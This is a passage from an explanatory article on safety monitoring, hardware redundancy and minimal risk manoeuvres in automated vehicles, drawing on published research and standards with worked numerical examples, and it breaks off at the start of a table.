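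This result depends on the rule that both sensors must confirm an obstacle. If either sensor were enough, the camera's 90-metre range would keep the score at 1 and the car could continue at 80 km/h, but no other sensor would check the camera beyond 60 metres. The graph applies whichever rule it is given, so engineers must decide which one is right.

They must also avoid counting a loss twice. If the radar also helped to estimate the car's own speed, and the graph multiplied scores instead of taking the lowest, one dirty radar could reduce the result to 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. To prevent this, the 2017 paper proposes storing a record of the measurements used for each combined score alongside that score.

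Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems*, tested such a graph on recorded data from a real prototype, adding simulated faults. The vehicle has four electric motors, one for each wheel. Experts rated each combination of conditions as good, probably good, probably bad or bad. The software converted these ratings into probabilities *P*₁ to *P*₄, and then into a single score:

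*b* = 0.5 + (*P*₁ + 0.33*P*₂ − 0.33*P*₃ − *P*₄) / 2

The score for "accelerate" fell from 90 per cent to 63 when one motor failed, and to 37 when two failed. "Decelerate" stayed at about 90 because the vehicle also had hydraulic brakes. The researchers suggest ruling out any manoeuvre that scores below 50 per cent. With one motor lost, "follow speed" scored about 54, so the vehicle could carry on. When its position estimate also deteriorated, the score fell to 34, leaving only "stop".

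These percentages look more precise than they are. In the formula, a definite "probably good" gives 66.5 per cent and a definite "probably bad" gives 33.5, so the scores of 63 and 37 largely repeat the experts' opinions. The simulation also assumed the vehicle detected each motor failure instantly. Schubert and colleagues say that their rules apply only to this one scenario and that relying on expert intuition would be risky in a vehicle released for use. The structure seems more useful than the numbers, because engineers can replace each opinion with a measured relationship.

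Experts can also forget skills when they draw graphs by hand. In Jatzkowski and colleagues' method, experts draw only a basic graph for each manoeuvre, and software adds the skills that the ODD requires. If someone adds traffic lights to the ODD, for example, the software can add the skill of recognising them.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany have combined several of these monitors in the Connected Dependability Cage. An onboard function monitor checks whether the system is behaving safely, and an onboard anomaly monitor checks whether the scene resembles those covered in development. Staff in a control centre watch live camera and lidar data from several vehicles.

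The version that Aniculaesei and colleagues described in 2023 had only the function monitor. It checked for obstacles in a zone based on the vehicle's braking path, and rejected camera images that were not sharp enough. An obstacle or a rejected image could trigger an emergency stop, which only a person could release. That person could then choose normal driving, a slower mode with a smaller zone, or manual driving from inside the vehicle or from the control centre. The EU rules do not allow a remote intervention operator to drive the vehicle from the control centre.

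On a test track in Braunschweig, the team drove a full-size electric vehicle called PLUTO towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h. After adjustment, it stopped at least one metre short of the obstacle. The lidars had produced "ghost" points where there was no object, so the team filtered the data until PLUTO could complete several laps without a needless stop. The vehicle still could not reliably distinguish the road surface from real obstacles.

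*Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (Aslam, Aniculaesei and colleagues, 2023) reports a demonstration on an enclosed site in Hamburg in 2022. PLUTO, planned for this project as at least a Level 3 vehicle, stopped one metre from a parked car that narrowed its route. After a remote operator looked at the scene and selected the slower mode, the vehicle drove through the gap. Stopping with the same margin may be harder in faster traffic. Braking at 4 m/s² takes about 4 metres from 20 km/h but 24 metres from 50 km/h, so the zone the vehicle checks for obstacles must be much longer and will include more harmless objects.

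In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) included the anomaly monitor in their tests with a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. They first attached a picture of a car to a box on the road. The camera software classified it as a truck, while the lidar software did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the safety zone, the function monitor detected the mismatch and triggered an emergency stop.

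In the other test, a person lay in the car's path. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, stopped the car and recorded the scene. After the researchers retrained the perception software with that recording, it recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. This shows that the recording and retraining process works, but recognising a scene after training on it is weak evidence that the software would recognise another person lying in another position at night.

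The 2026 design also includes a simpler perception system without AI, which is meant to take over when the anomaly monitor raises an alarm. The researchers had not yet tested this switchover, and they assessed both monitors only qualitatively. Four years of demonstrations have therefore shown that the parts can work on quiet sites, but not how many real problems they would miss or how often they would stop a vehicle unnecessarily.

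### Sixty needless stops a day

Suppose each vehicle in a fleet of 4,000 drives 15 hours a day, for a total of 60,000 hours. If the monitors raise one false alarm per 1,000 hours and a real fault occurs once per 10,000 hours, the fleet makes 66 stops a day, 60 of them unnecessary.

Yet these monitors are already very good. If they check the vehicle ten times a second, one false alarm per 1,000 hours means one mistake in 36 million checks. Needless stops outnumber necessary ones only because real faults are so rare. Supporting even this rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 hours without a false alarm, far longer than a short track test.

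The value of the alarms depends on how often needless stops and ignored faults lead to crashes. Suppose one in 1,000 needless stops leads to a crash, compared with one in ten real faults that the vehicle ignores. The 60 false alarms then cause 0.06 crashes a day, while responding to the six real faults prevents nearly 0.6, so the monitors are clearly worth having. But if engineers made them more sensitive, so that they caught another 0.3 faults a day but raised twice as many false alarms, the change would prevent about 0.03 crashes a day and cause another 0.06.

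A monitor can wait for several alarms in a row before it reacts. At ten checks a second, waiting for three alarms delays the reaction by another 0.2 seconds, or 3.3 metres at 60 km/h. Waiting helps with a single bad image but not with glare that lasts two seconds. The Clausthal team reduces needless alarms by comparing only objects inside the safety zone. The vehicle could also respond to an uncertain alarm by slowing down and checking again instead of stopping immediately.

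After repeated false alarms, an operator may also be too quick to release a vehicle that has a real fault.

### What the monitors miss

Aslam and colleagues' 2024 cross-check treats two empty object lists as consistent, because otherwise the vehicle would stop on every empty road. But if both sensors miss the same pedestrian, both lists are also empty, and the monitor finds no inconsistency. The same paper mentions a 2016 crash in which neither Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, nor the driver detected a white-sided lorry against a bright sky.

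Comparing several neural networks has a similar weakness, because networks trained on the same data may all give the same wrong answer with high confidence. An anomaly detector may also miss an unfamiliar object if it reconstructs the object well enough to keep the error below its threshold.

One response is to add a perception system that works differently. The Clausthal team's simpler system groups lidar points into clusters and compares their shapes with fixed models, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. It uses no training data, so it cannot share a learned system's gaps in that data. A person lying down might not fit the cylinder, but the system could still report that something solid is in the way. It would be of little use, however, if spray had blocked the lidar.

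Conservative limits, such as slowing down in all heavy rain, help even when the monitors have not detected a problem. However, they also make journeys slower on the many wet days when the lidar is working well enough.

The third reply is to learn from vehicles in service. A fleet driving 60,000 hours a day would encounter a once-in-a-million-hours event about every 17 days, so engineers could correct a weakness long before most vehicles encountered it. But the Cage starts its automatic recording when a monitor raises an alarm, so it would not capture an event that no monitor detected. To find such events, operators would also have to examine collisions, sudden braking and a random sample of apparently uneventful driving.

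## How does the vehicle keep control after a part has failed?

Detecting a fault helps little unless enough of the vehicle still works to respond. Even stopping in the lane from 60 km/h takes 4.2 seconds and requires electricity, a computer, brakes and usually steering. Engineers keep these available through redundancy, which means having more than one way to do the same job. They describe the result with terms such as "fail-operational" and "fail-safe".

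Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* that many papers on automated driving used terms such as "fail-operational" without defining them. Some authors who did define "fail-operational" meant that a system keeps just enough function to reach a safe state, and others meant that it carries on as normal. After a failure, a taxi built to the first definition would leave its passengers at the roadside, while one built to the second would take them to their destination.

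### Fail-operational, fail-degraded and fail-safe

Stolte and colleagues classify a system by whether it has a fault, whether it is still in a safe state, whether it still does its job, and how well. A safe state is one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. For a combination of faults *f*, the system's operability *o*(*f*) is:

- 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its specified function
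- 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide that function
- −1 otherwise

They then compare the available performance *p*ₐ(*f*) with the nominal performance *p*ₙ, which engineers expect from a fault-free system.

| Term | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | No fault, *o* = 1, *p*ₐ ≥ *p*ₙ | Everything works |
| Fail-operational | *o*(*f*) = 1, *p*ₐ(*f*) ≥ *p*ₙ | Full performance despite the fault |
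| Fail-degraded | *o*(*f*) = 1, *p*ₐ(*f*) < *p*ₙ | Reduced but safe performance |
| Fail-safe | *o*(*f*) = 0 | The function ends and the system goes to a safe state |
| Fail-unsafe | *o*(*f*) = −1 | No safe state |

In their first example, two motors, A and B, move the same steering rack. When A fails, a safety mechanism makes it go limp, so it stops steering but does not resist B. Motor A is then fail-safe, but whether the steering as a whole is fail-operational or fail-degraded depends on B. Suppose the specification requires 10 units of steering force. If B can supply all 10, the steering is fail-operational. If B can supply only 6, but that is enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If A jams instead of going limp, B may be unable to move the rack at all, and the steering is fail-unsafe.

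Each label therefore applies to a system only for a particular combination of faults. A vehicle with 18 parts, each of which either works or doesn't, has 18 possible single faults, 153 pairs and 262,143 combinations in total. To call the whole vehicle fail-operational, engineers would have to know that it keeps full performance under every combination. Car makers often consider only one fault at a time, so "fail-operational" usually carries the unstated assumption that only one part has failed.

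The definition of fail-safe requires the final state to be safe. Stolte and colleagues point out that the risk in a minimal risk condition (MRC) may still exceed the acceptable level. A taxi that performs its manoeuvre perfectly but stops in a fast lane just beyond the crest of a hill may still count as fail-unsafe.

The taxonomy covers faults and assumes that engineers have already dealt with functional insufficiencies. Its developers also question whether faults in a real, complex vehicle divide neatly into separate items. Manufacturers had not yet tried the definitions in series production.

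### Safe Halt

The second example is a Level 4 automated driving system (ADS) with a separate emergency function called Safe Halt, from the German research project UNICAR*agil*. It works as follows:

1. The normal driving software plans the route ahead. It also chooses a stopping place and plans an emergency path to it, with a maximum speed for each point.
2. An independent perception system watches the corridor along the emergency path and lists any obstacles.
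3. Safe Halt uses the path, the speed limits and the obstacles to work out how fast the vehicle should move along the path.
4. A selector checks the health of the other parts and passes either the normal plan or the emergency plan to the steering and brakes.

Suppose this ADS drives a taxi that serves 200 destinations. If a fault leaves all 200 available at the usual speed and comfort, the ADS is fail-operational. If 40 become unreachable, or every trip takes longer, it is fail-degraded. If none can be reached, the ADS is still fail-safe if its normal software can still perform the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). It is also fail-safe if that software crashes completely but Safe Halt stops the taxi. In that case, the normal software on its own is fail-unsafe (*o* = −1), but the ADS as a whole is fail-safe (*o* = 0).

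This design is attractive because Safe Halt has very little to do. It does not have to interpret a junction or choose a place to stop, because the normal software did both before it failed. But any errors in that software's plan carry over to Safe Halt. If the software had miscalculated the vehicle's position, the emergency path could lead off the road, where the independent perception system might detect a wall but miss a ditch. Safe Halt also adjusts only the speed, so it can brake for a pedestrian who steps onto the path but cannot steer around one.

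Both plans pass through the same selector, which must be fail-operational, and then go to the same steering and brakes, so a backup for the driving software protects the vehicle only if these parts also keep working.

### Six links that must survive

| Link | What the backup must do | For how long | What could defeat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Supply everything needed for the manoeuvre, at peak load | Until the stop, then for lights and communication | A short circuit where the two supplies meet |
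| Computing | Follow a safe path, or continue driving | Until the stop or the end of the trip | The same software error, or a shared cooling failure |
| Communication | Deliver commands to steering and brakes on time | As long as the computer | A crash that cuts two cables laid side by side |
| Sensing | Cover the path as far as the stopping distance | As long as the vehicle moves | Spray, dirt or a blow to a shared mounting |
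| Steering | Hold the lane and, if planned, reach the shoulder | As long as the vehicle moves | A jammed steering rack |
| Braking | Stop the vehicle and hold it still | Until someone recovers the vehicle | Ice, or damage to brake discs that both systems use |

A fallback needs little energy. If the computers, sensors, steering and brakes draw 2 kilowatts on average, a 90-second drive to a lay-by uses 50 watt-hours. Hazard lights that draw 40 watts for two hours afterwards use another 80 watt-hours. Peak power is harder to provide, because an old battery may hold plenty of energy but its voltage may still collapse when the steering and brakes both need full power.

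A backup computer has to be running before the main one fails. If the backup took 30 seconds to start, a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h would cover 500 metres in the meantime. The backup also needs up-to-date information about the vehicle's position and surroundings, or its first steering command may be wrong. Delays in sending commands cause similar trouble, because at that speed a command that arrives 0.3 seconds late takes effect 5 metres too far down the road.

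The range a backup sensor needs depends on the vehicle's speed. A vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs a clear view of 43 metres at 60 km/h and 110 metres at 100 km/h. A backup lidar with a range of 50 metres would be enough in town but not on a motorway. To pull over, the vehicle must also detect traffic beside and behind it.

Steering and braking backups may be weaker than the main systems, as long as the vehicle adapts its driving. Suppose the main brakes can slow a vehicle at 8 m/s² and the backup at only 4. At 60 km/h, the shortest stopping distance doubles from 17 metres to 35. The vehicle would have to slow to 42 km/h before it could stop within 17 metres again, so it should start slowing as soon as the main brakes fail, even if nothing is in its way.

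### Duplicates, simpler backups and supervisors

The obvious backup for a part is a second copy of it. A copy protects well against random hardware faults, since two chips rarely burn out within the same minute, but it does little against software errors, because two identical computers that receive the same data will probably make the same mistake.

Törngren and colleagues had two further objections to duplicating the main driving function. First, engineers would still have to show that this very complex function is safe. Second, if they made the two channels different to avoid shared errors, the channels would sometimes disagree, and the vehicle would need a way to decide between them.

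A simpler independent backup, such as Safe Halt, avoids part of this problem. Engineers can examine it more thoroughly because it does less, and it is less likely to share an error with the main system. However, it can only stop the vehicle, and it needs something to decide when it should take over.

In a 2018 design by Törngren and colleagues, a safety supervisor with two parts keeps the vehicle under control after a failure. One part monitors the main channel and can disconnect it. The other constantly plans how to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition (MRC), so that a plan is ready when the main channel is disconnected. The supervisor has its own highly reliable sensors and uses simple, predictable algorithms.

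The backup channel takes over on two kinds of evidence. Internal evidence includes an error message from the main channel, or a difference between that channel's planned path and the vehicle's actual path. External evidence is a traffic situation whose estimated risk over the next few seconds exceeds a limit. The external check is needed because internal checks alone are unlikely to catch every error.

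High risk alone does not show that the main channel has failed. If a lorry cuts in and leaves a gap of 8 metres, the risk is high even though the ADS is working correctly. The main channel should then respond, and the supervisor should take over only if it doesn't. The supervisor's waiting time has to be set long enough to avoid interrupting a main channel that was about to brake, but short enough to act before the gap is gone.

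The main channel also monitors the supervisor. If the supervisor's regular "live signal" stops, the main channel takes the vehicle to an MRC, because it would otherwise be driving without a backup. This is cheaper than giving the supervisor its own backup, but it means that a fault in either channel ends the trip. Törngren and colleagues proposed the design but had not yet built or tested it. They were also unsure whether a supervisor could make up for the main channel's performance limits, since simpler and more cautious perception might miss fewer obstacles but detect more that aren't there.

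In unequal redundancy, the channels have quite different abilities. The Clausthal team's design, for example, combines AI perception models with a simpler rule-based lidar system. Aslam and colleagues compare the problem of choosing between the channels to a Byzantine failure, in which a faulty component sends plausible but wrong information instead of sending nothing.

The design responds in two stages. If one AI model's results differ from the majority's, a voter excludes them. If the anomaly monitor classifies the whole scene as unfamiliar, a switch excludes all the AI models and uses the rule-based system instead. This is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the anomaly monitor. A false alarm makes the vehicle replace good perception with poor perception, and a missed alarm leaves it using the AI models when the rule-based backup is better informed.

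The best of these designs varies from link to link, and a vehicle can combine identical copies with diverse ones. Identical copies suit power supplies and motors, where most faults are physical. Perception and driving software need diversity more, because their most dangerous errors are likely to be common to every identical copy.

### What driverless taxis carry

Waymo has changed how it describes its computers. Waymo (2020) said that each vehicle had a secondary computer that could take over from the main one and bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes computing hardware designed "like two independent engines", which normally work together as one unit, but if one has a fault, the other takes over.

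The newer description would fit any of three categories, although it sounds more capable. The computing is fail-operational if one half can do all the work at full performance, fail-degraded if the vehicle has to drive more slowly, and fail-safe if the remaining half can only stop the vehicle. Waymo calls the takeover seamless but doesn't say how long it takes. The computers use the vehicle's liquid cooling system, which would be a common cause of failure if both halves depended on the same pump.

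For the other links, Waymo's undated page on backup systems lists:

- a full second braking system, which can stop the vehicle if the first fails
- two steering motors with separate controllers and power supplies
- independent power sources for the critical driving systems
- separate collision avoidance systems

More redundancy does not necessarily require more parts. According to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*, the system that entered driverless service in February 2026 has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, 42 per cent fewer sensors than its predecessor. Waymo (2026) says that this reduces costs without lowering its safety standards. This is quite possible, because one sensor with a wide, sharp view can replace several poorer ones. But each remaining sensor may then cover more of the surroundings, so it matters how large a gap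 one failure would leave.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, designed its vehicle from scratch. Axios' *The robotaxi era will require a rethinking of vehicle safety* (2021) reported that it has two batteries and two motors and can operate with only one battery or only one motor. The vehicle can drive in both directions and steer all four wheels, and Zoox (2025) says this steering system always provides a backup. With steering at both ends, the vehicle may still be able to steer if one steering rack jams.

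Trade magazine EVMagz calls the Zoox vehicle fail-operational and reports that it can pull over, switch on its hazard lights and open its doors when a battery or power converter fails. In Stolte and colleagues' terms, a vehicle that ends its trip like this is fail-safe, even if its power supply is fail-operational. Ending the trip this way is acceptable, but "fail-operational" here does not mean that the vehicle will reach its destination.

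None of this hardware corrects a bad decision by computers that are working properly. Fox News reported in August 2026 that Waymo had recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles after some of its taxis entered closed motorway construction zones. A second computer running the same software could well have made the same choice.

### The planned response determines the hardware

The Zoox example shows that a vehicle may be programmed to stop even when it could continue on one battery. If engineers know that it will always stop in that case, they can make the second battery much smaller. Ferreira and Fallahi turn this idea into a design method in which engineers first choose what the vehicle should do after each fault, then work out which parts it needs to do it.

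One paper describes a synthetic Level 4 vehicle with three modes: full driving, degraded driving and a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) only. In the initial assignment, the vehicle switches to degraded driving if a camera, lidar, radar, computer, network path or power path fails, or if a sensor is misaligned or dirty. Steering or brake actuator faults and long network delays allow only an MRM. Each mode requires the vehicle to retain a minimum share of its original capability.

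| Mode | Perception | Localisation | Planning | Control | Safety and fallback functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full driving | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Degraded driving | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| MRM only | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For example, if a fault leaves the vehicle with 0.85 of its control capability, it is allowed to perform an MRM but not to carry on driving. The thresholds are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to derive its own from tests and its safety case.

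Every design must then pass two safety checks. The first looks at the layers each required capability depends on, such as sensing, computing and power. The weakest layer's score must reach the threshold, so a strong computer cannot make up for a weak power supply. The second check applies the sensing thresholds separately to the front, rear, left and right. Only designs that pass both checks are compared on cost.

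The original design passed the first check but failed the second in six cases. In the worst case, the score for measuring the speed of objects ahead in fog after the radars had failed was about 0.13 below the requirement. Cameras and lidars measure speed less well than radar even in clear weather, and fog weakens them more. If the requirement was the full 0.70 for degraded driving, the score was still about 0.57, which is enough for an MRM.

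Ferreira and Fallahi changed the planned response to a camera, lidar or radar failure rather than adding sensors. The vehicle would now stop after such a failure, and with this change the same hardware passed. Across all the designs with one sensor removed, requiring only a minimal risk maneuver (MRM) after every type of sensing fault reduced additional directional failures from 292 to 73.

Removing parts achieved little, because the rear camera was the only part the vehicle could do without, and it could not do without any two parts at once. Combining functions worked better. The cheapest design transferred half of the rear lidar's contribution to the front lidar and removed the rear unit, which cut the modelled lifecycle cost by 5.55 per cent. This design depended on the vehicle responding to four of the five types of sensing fault with a minimal risk manoeuvre instead of degraded driving.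 When Ferreira and Fallahi varied their cost assumptions 5,000 times, the saving varied widely, with a median of 4.8 per cent and a minimum of 0.7 per cent.

These figures describe an invented vehicle with invented costs, so they do not show that a real taxi could do without its rear lidar. The calculation also leaves out towing, interrupted trips and time off the road. If the parts cost €100,000 over their lifetime, the new design saves about €5,550. If each additional stop costs €300, 19 stops would cancel that saving. With one such fault every 1,000 hours and ten hours of driving a day, this would take just over five years. Dirty sensors alone might cause far more stops.

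The method is more persuasive than the saving. It requires engineers to state what each spare part is for, and it shows that a manufacturer can use less hardware if its vehicles stop more often. This shifts some of the burden to passengers and to drivers who encounter a stopped vehicle, which the manufacturer's parts budget does not include.

### Does redundancy create more faults than it prevents?

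A vehicle with a backup for every part has more parts that can break, more connections and more software to manage them. Mohan observed that automation already makes vehicles drastically more complex. Adding still more equipment may not make them safer.

Redundancy increases the number of faults, but a fault in one steering control no longer means a loss of steering. If each control fails once in 100,000 hours, as in the earlier example, a vehicle with two has a steering fault every 50,000 hours on average. If the vehicle detects the fault at once, the second control has only a one in four million chance of failing during the 90-second drive to a lay-by, so the vehicle would lose both once in 200 billion hours.

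That figure is far too optimistic, because it assumes that the controls fail independently and that switching from one to the other never goes wrong. Suppose the switch disables both controls once in ten million hours. The vehicle then loses its steering at about that rate, which is 20,000 times the calculated rate but still only a hundredth of the rate with a single control. If the switch disabled both once in 100,000 hours, the second control would bring no benefit.

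The objection is right that the danger lies in the switch, but that is a reason to keep the switch simple and test it at least as hard as the parts it connects, not to leave out the backup. This is fairly easy for steering motors, since a controller can measure whether a motor is producing the right force. It is much harder when the switch depends on determining which of two descriptions of a street is correct.

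Törngren and colleagues were concerned that the main channel and its supervisor could interfere with each other and create new kinds of failure. For instance, the main channel might begin to swerve around an obstacle just as the supervisor takes over and brakes in a straight line. Either response alone might have avoided the collision, but starting one and switching to the other might not. Testing each channel separately would not reveal this problem, so engineers have to test the handover itself, at different speeds and at awkward moments.

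Restricting the operational design domain (ODD) can make the backup system simpler. A shuttle that runs at 20 km/h in its own lane has little traffic behind it and can stop in about 4 metres when braking at 4 m/s². Its backup may need only brakes, a simple obstacle sensor and enough steering to stay in the lane for the 1.4 seconds it takes to stop. A taxi on a motorway needs a much more capable backup, because stopping where it is may be the most dangerous option.

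## When should the vehicle slow down, carry on or stop, and where?

After a fault, a driverless vehicle can often still slow down, carry on or stop. The best choice depends on which parts of the vehicle still work, where it could stop nearby and how long it would have to stay there.

| Response | What must still work | When it might be suitable | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on unchanged | Everything the route requires | One of two overlapping cameras fails | The next fault may be much more serious |
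| Lower the speed | Sensing as far as the new stopping distance | Slush halves the radar's range | Faster traffic comes up behind |
| Restrict the ODD | Full driving ability in the remaining conditions | A camera needed only at night fails at noon | Some trips become impossible |
| Finish the trip, then withdraw | Safe driving for perhaps half an hour | A cooling fan fails but the computer stays cool enough | More time for a second fault |
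| Leave the road | Steering and sensing on all sides | Fog is a few minutes away | The next exit may be too far |
| Stop on the shoulder | Steering, with sensing beside and behind | The main steering motor fails on a motorway | The vehicle may have to cross a lane |
| Stop in the lane | Brakes and enough steering to follow the lane | Most of the sensors fail | Another vehicle may run into it |
| Brake hard | Brakes | Perception fails just before a crossing | The driver behind may react too late |

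*Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, describes two contrasting responses to sensor problems. A vehicle with a minor sensor fault on a fast road might move to the hard shoulder, slow down gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt immediately.

The law scholar who wrote the Stanford Center for Internet and Society criticism once proposed a hierarchy of stopping places: an active lane, a narrow shoulder, a wide shoulder, a car park and the entrance to a hospital emergency department. The best place depends on why the vehicle is stopping. The hospital entrance is ideal for a passenger with chest pains but a poor destination for a taxi with failing brakes.

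### Driving on within narrower limits

A restricted ODD is the part of the normal ODD in which a vehicle can still drive after losing some capability. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Colwell and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, using the example of a sensor failure that shortens the vehicle's detection range. Despite the restriction, the vehicle may still be able to complete its trip.

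If a vehicle has only the 50-metre backup lidar from the earlier example, its restricted ODD might include city streets but not motorways. A vehicle in the city when the fault occurs is still within that ODD, but one travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway is already outside it and still has to get off the motorway or stop.

Engineers can also divide up the ODD of a fault-free vehicle. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) proposed splitting it into many "µODDs" (micro-ODDs), each covering a limited range of conditions. They were working with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for the distance a vehicle must keep. These formulas need worst-case values for factors such as grip, and the worst case over a whole ODD can be very bad.

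For example, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road stops from 50 km/h in 14 metres. On ice, where it might manage only 1 m/s², it needs 96 metres. To stop within 14 metres on ice, it would have to drive at no more than 19 km/h. If one set of limits covered both conditions, the car would have to drive that slowly on dry roads too. With two µODDs, it only has to slow down on ice.

The vehicle switches between µODDs as its estimate of the conditions changes. Any state that fits no other µODD falls into a "defensive" one, where the vehicle would usually stop. Koopman and colleagues also wanted engineers to check the mathematics for each µODD by physically testing its calculated worst case on a track.

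This works only if the vehicle detects the change in time. Slowing from 50 to 19 km/h takes 21 metres when braking at 4 m/s² on the dry road before the ice, but 83 metres on the ice. The number of combinations of conditions and faults also grows quickly. Three levels each of grip, visibility and traffic give 27 µODDs. If the vehicle has 18 parts that can fail, and no more than one fails at a time, engineers have 513 combinations to consider, including those with no fault. Many will share the same speed limit, but engineers have to establish which ones do.

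### The standard manoeuvres

ISO 23793-1 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2024) classifies MRMs for cars and other light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. It distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the road shoulder.

| Type | What the vehicle does | Where the requirements are |
|---|---|---|
| 1, straight stop | Brakes and stays stable, without having to follow the lane | ISO 23793-1 |
| 2, in-lane stop | Brakes while following its lane | ISO 23793-1 |
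| 3, road-shoulder stop | Leaves the traffic lane and stops beside it | ISO 23793-2, in preparation |

The straight stop needs the least equipment but suits the fewest roads. On the earlier bend with a 200-metre radius, a car that ran straight on crossed the edge of its lane after 18 metres. Braking at 4 m/s², it can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 43 km/h or less.

For the two simpler types, the standard sets requirements for speed during the manoeuvre, detection, acceleration, sideways control and the stopping place. It describes a basic test of the manoeuvre, including conditions for the vehicle and the test course, and a test in which a person takes over partway through. The takeover test is of little use for a vehicle without a steering wheel.

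No published part yet covers the road-shoulder stop, which matters most on fast roads. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* project for Part 2, registered in August 2024, is to cover the stop's control strategy, response to failures and test methods. Kröger and Brettin still referred to Part 2 as a draft in 2026.

According to ISO, the purpose of an MRM is to stop the vehicle as safely as possible rather than as quickly as possible. The vehicle may break a traffic rule to do so, for instance by stopping where it is illegal. It may switch to another type of manoeuvre on the way, and its collision avoidance keeps working throughout.

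Once an MRM has begun, the ADS is not allowed to return to normal driving by itself. After a false alarm, the vehicle therefore has to complete the stop even if the problem disappears after two seconds. Slowing down while the ADS can still perform the whole DDT is not an MRM, so the ADS can speed up again if the alarm proves false.

The standard covers the principles for choosing a type of manoeuvre, but not how to detect a failure or when to start the manoeuvre, because, according to ISO, the industry has no general agreement on how to classify the many possible causes. A vehicle could therefore perform an excellent in-lane stop in the test, yet stop in its lane on the road when it should have driven on.

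### Comparing the expected harm

The choice between stopping now and driving further comes down to a comparison of expected harm. For each option, this is roughly:

*H* = *mt* + *sT*

Here *m* is the expected harm per minute of driving with the vehicle's residual capability, and *t* is the number of minutes it drives. *s* is the expected harm per minute at the stopping place, and *T* is how long the vehicle stands there. Stopping at once keeps *t* small but may make *s* very large.

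Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway when a fault leaves it dependent on its backup steering and brakes. It has three options:

- It can brake at 4 m/s², the most that the EU rules normally aim for, and stop in its lane after 96 metres and 7 seconds.
- It can slow to 60 km/h and drive to a refuge 500 metres ahead, which takes about 30 seconds.
- It can finish its trip, which takes another 30 minutes.

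The backup fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and each failure while the vehicle is moving causes a crash. The vehicle stands for 20 minutes whether it stops in its lane or in the refuge. The chance that someone runs into it is 1 in 10,000 per minute in the lane and 1 in a million per minute in the refuge. All these rates are illustrative.

| Option | Chance of losing the backup | Crashes from losing the backup, per million faults | Collisions with the stopped vehicle, per million faults | Total |
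|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 1 in 5.1 million | 0.2 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Drive to the refuge | 1 in 1.2 million | 0.8 | 20 | 21 |
| Finish the trip | 1 in 20,000 | 50 | None | 50 |

Driving to the refuge gives the backup more than four times as long to fail, but this adds less than one crash per million faults, while stopping in the lane adds almost 2,000. Even if remote staff could get the vehicle moving again after one minute, there would still be about 100 collisions per million stops in the lane.

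This calculation assumes that the vehicle drives well on its backup. If its sensors are also damaged, it may hit something on the way to the refuge. Driving there becomes as dangerous as stopping in the lane if the vehicle would crash about once in every three hours of such driving. A vehicle with no forward sensing would probably crash more often than that and should stop in its lane, whereas one with a slightly reduced lidar range should drive to the refuge.

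Suppose that on a quiet street, stopping in the lane leads to only 20 collisions per million stops, and stopping in a parking bay a minute's drive away leads to two. The vehicle should then stop in the lane if driving on with damaged sensors would cause a crash more than about once in 1,000 hours. Kröger and Brettin similarly consider stopping in the lane less critical on urban and rural roads than on a motorway, because the difference in speed is smaller and drivers are more used to stopped vehicles.

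Finishing the trip is worse than using the refuge in this example, but a better backup could change that. If the backup failed only once in 100,000 hours, finishing the trip would cause 5 crashes per million faults, compared with 20 for the refuge. Finishing would still be the better choice only if damaged sensors or other weaknesses added less than about one crash per 33,000 hours. That standard is hard to meet for a vehicle with a known fault, so driving in a degraded state for half an hour requires much stronger evidence of safety than doing so for half a minute.

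The result also has to be multiplied by how often such stops happen. Gyllenhammar and colleagues (2021), whose work Kröger and Brettin summarise, proposed judging an MRC by how often the manoeuvres happen, how risky the stopping position is and how quickly someone resolves the situation. Fewer faults, safer stopping places or faster vehicle recovery could therefore reduce a fleet's risk.

### How hard should it brake?

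A vehicle that stops in its lane can be hit while it is still braking. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated this for remotely driven cars that have no ADS and brake when they lose their radio link. The driver behind a Level 4 vehicle that brakes because of an internal fault has much the same problem, since there is no red light or pedestrian to explain the braking.

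The researchers used drone recordings of a straight urban road with a 50 km/h limit. They selected about 186,000 moments when one vehicle was following another, and simulated what would happen if the front vehicle braked to a standstill. The front vehicle braked at either 3.41 m/s², which they regarded as realistic for a human driver, or half that rate. The driver behind reacted after a fixed delay and never braked harder than 3.41 m/s².

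They modelled that driver in two ways. In the sudden braking model, the driver brakes at the full 3.41 m/s² after the delay. In the intelligent driver model, which researchers mainly use to study traffic flow, braking depends on the gap and both vehicles' speeds. The table gives the percentage of starting scenes that ended in a collision, with the sudden braking model first.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Vehicle in front brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Vehicle in front brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
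|---|---|---|
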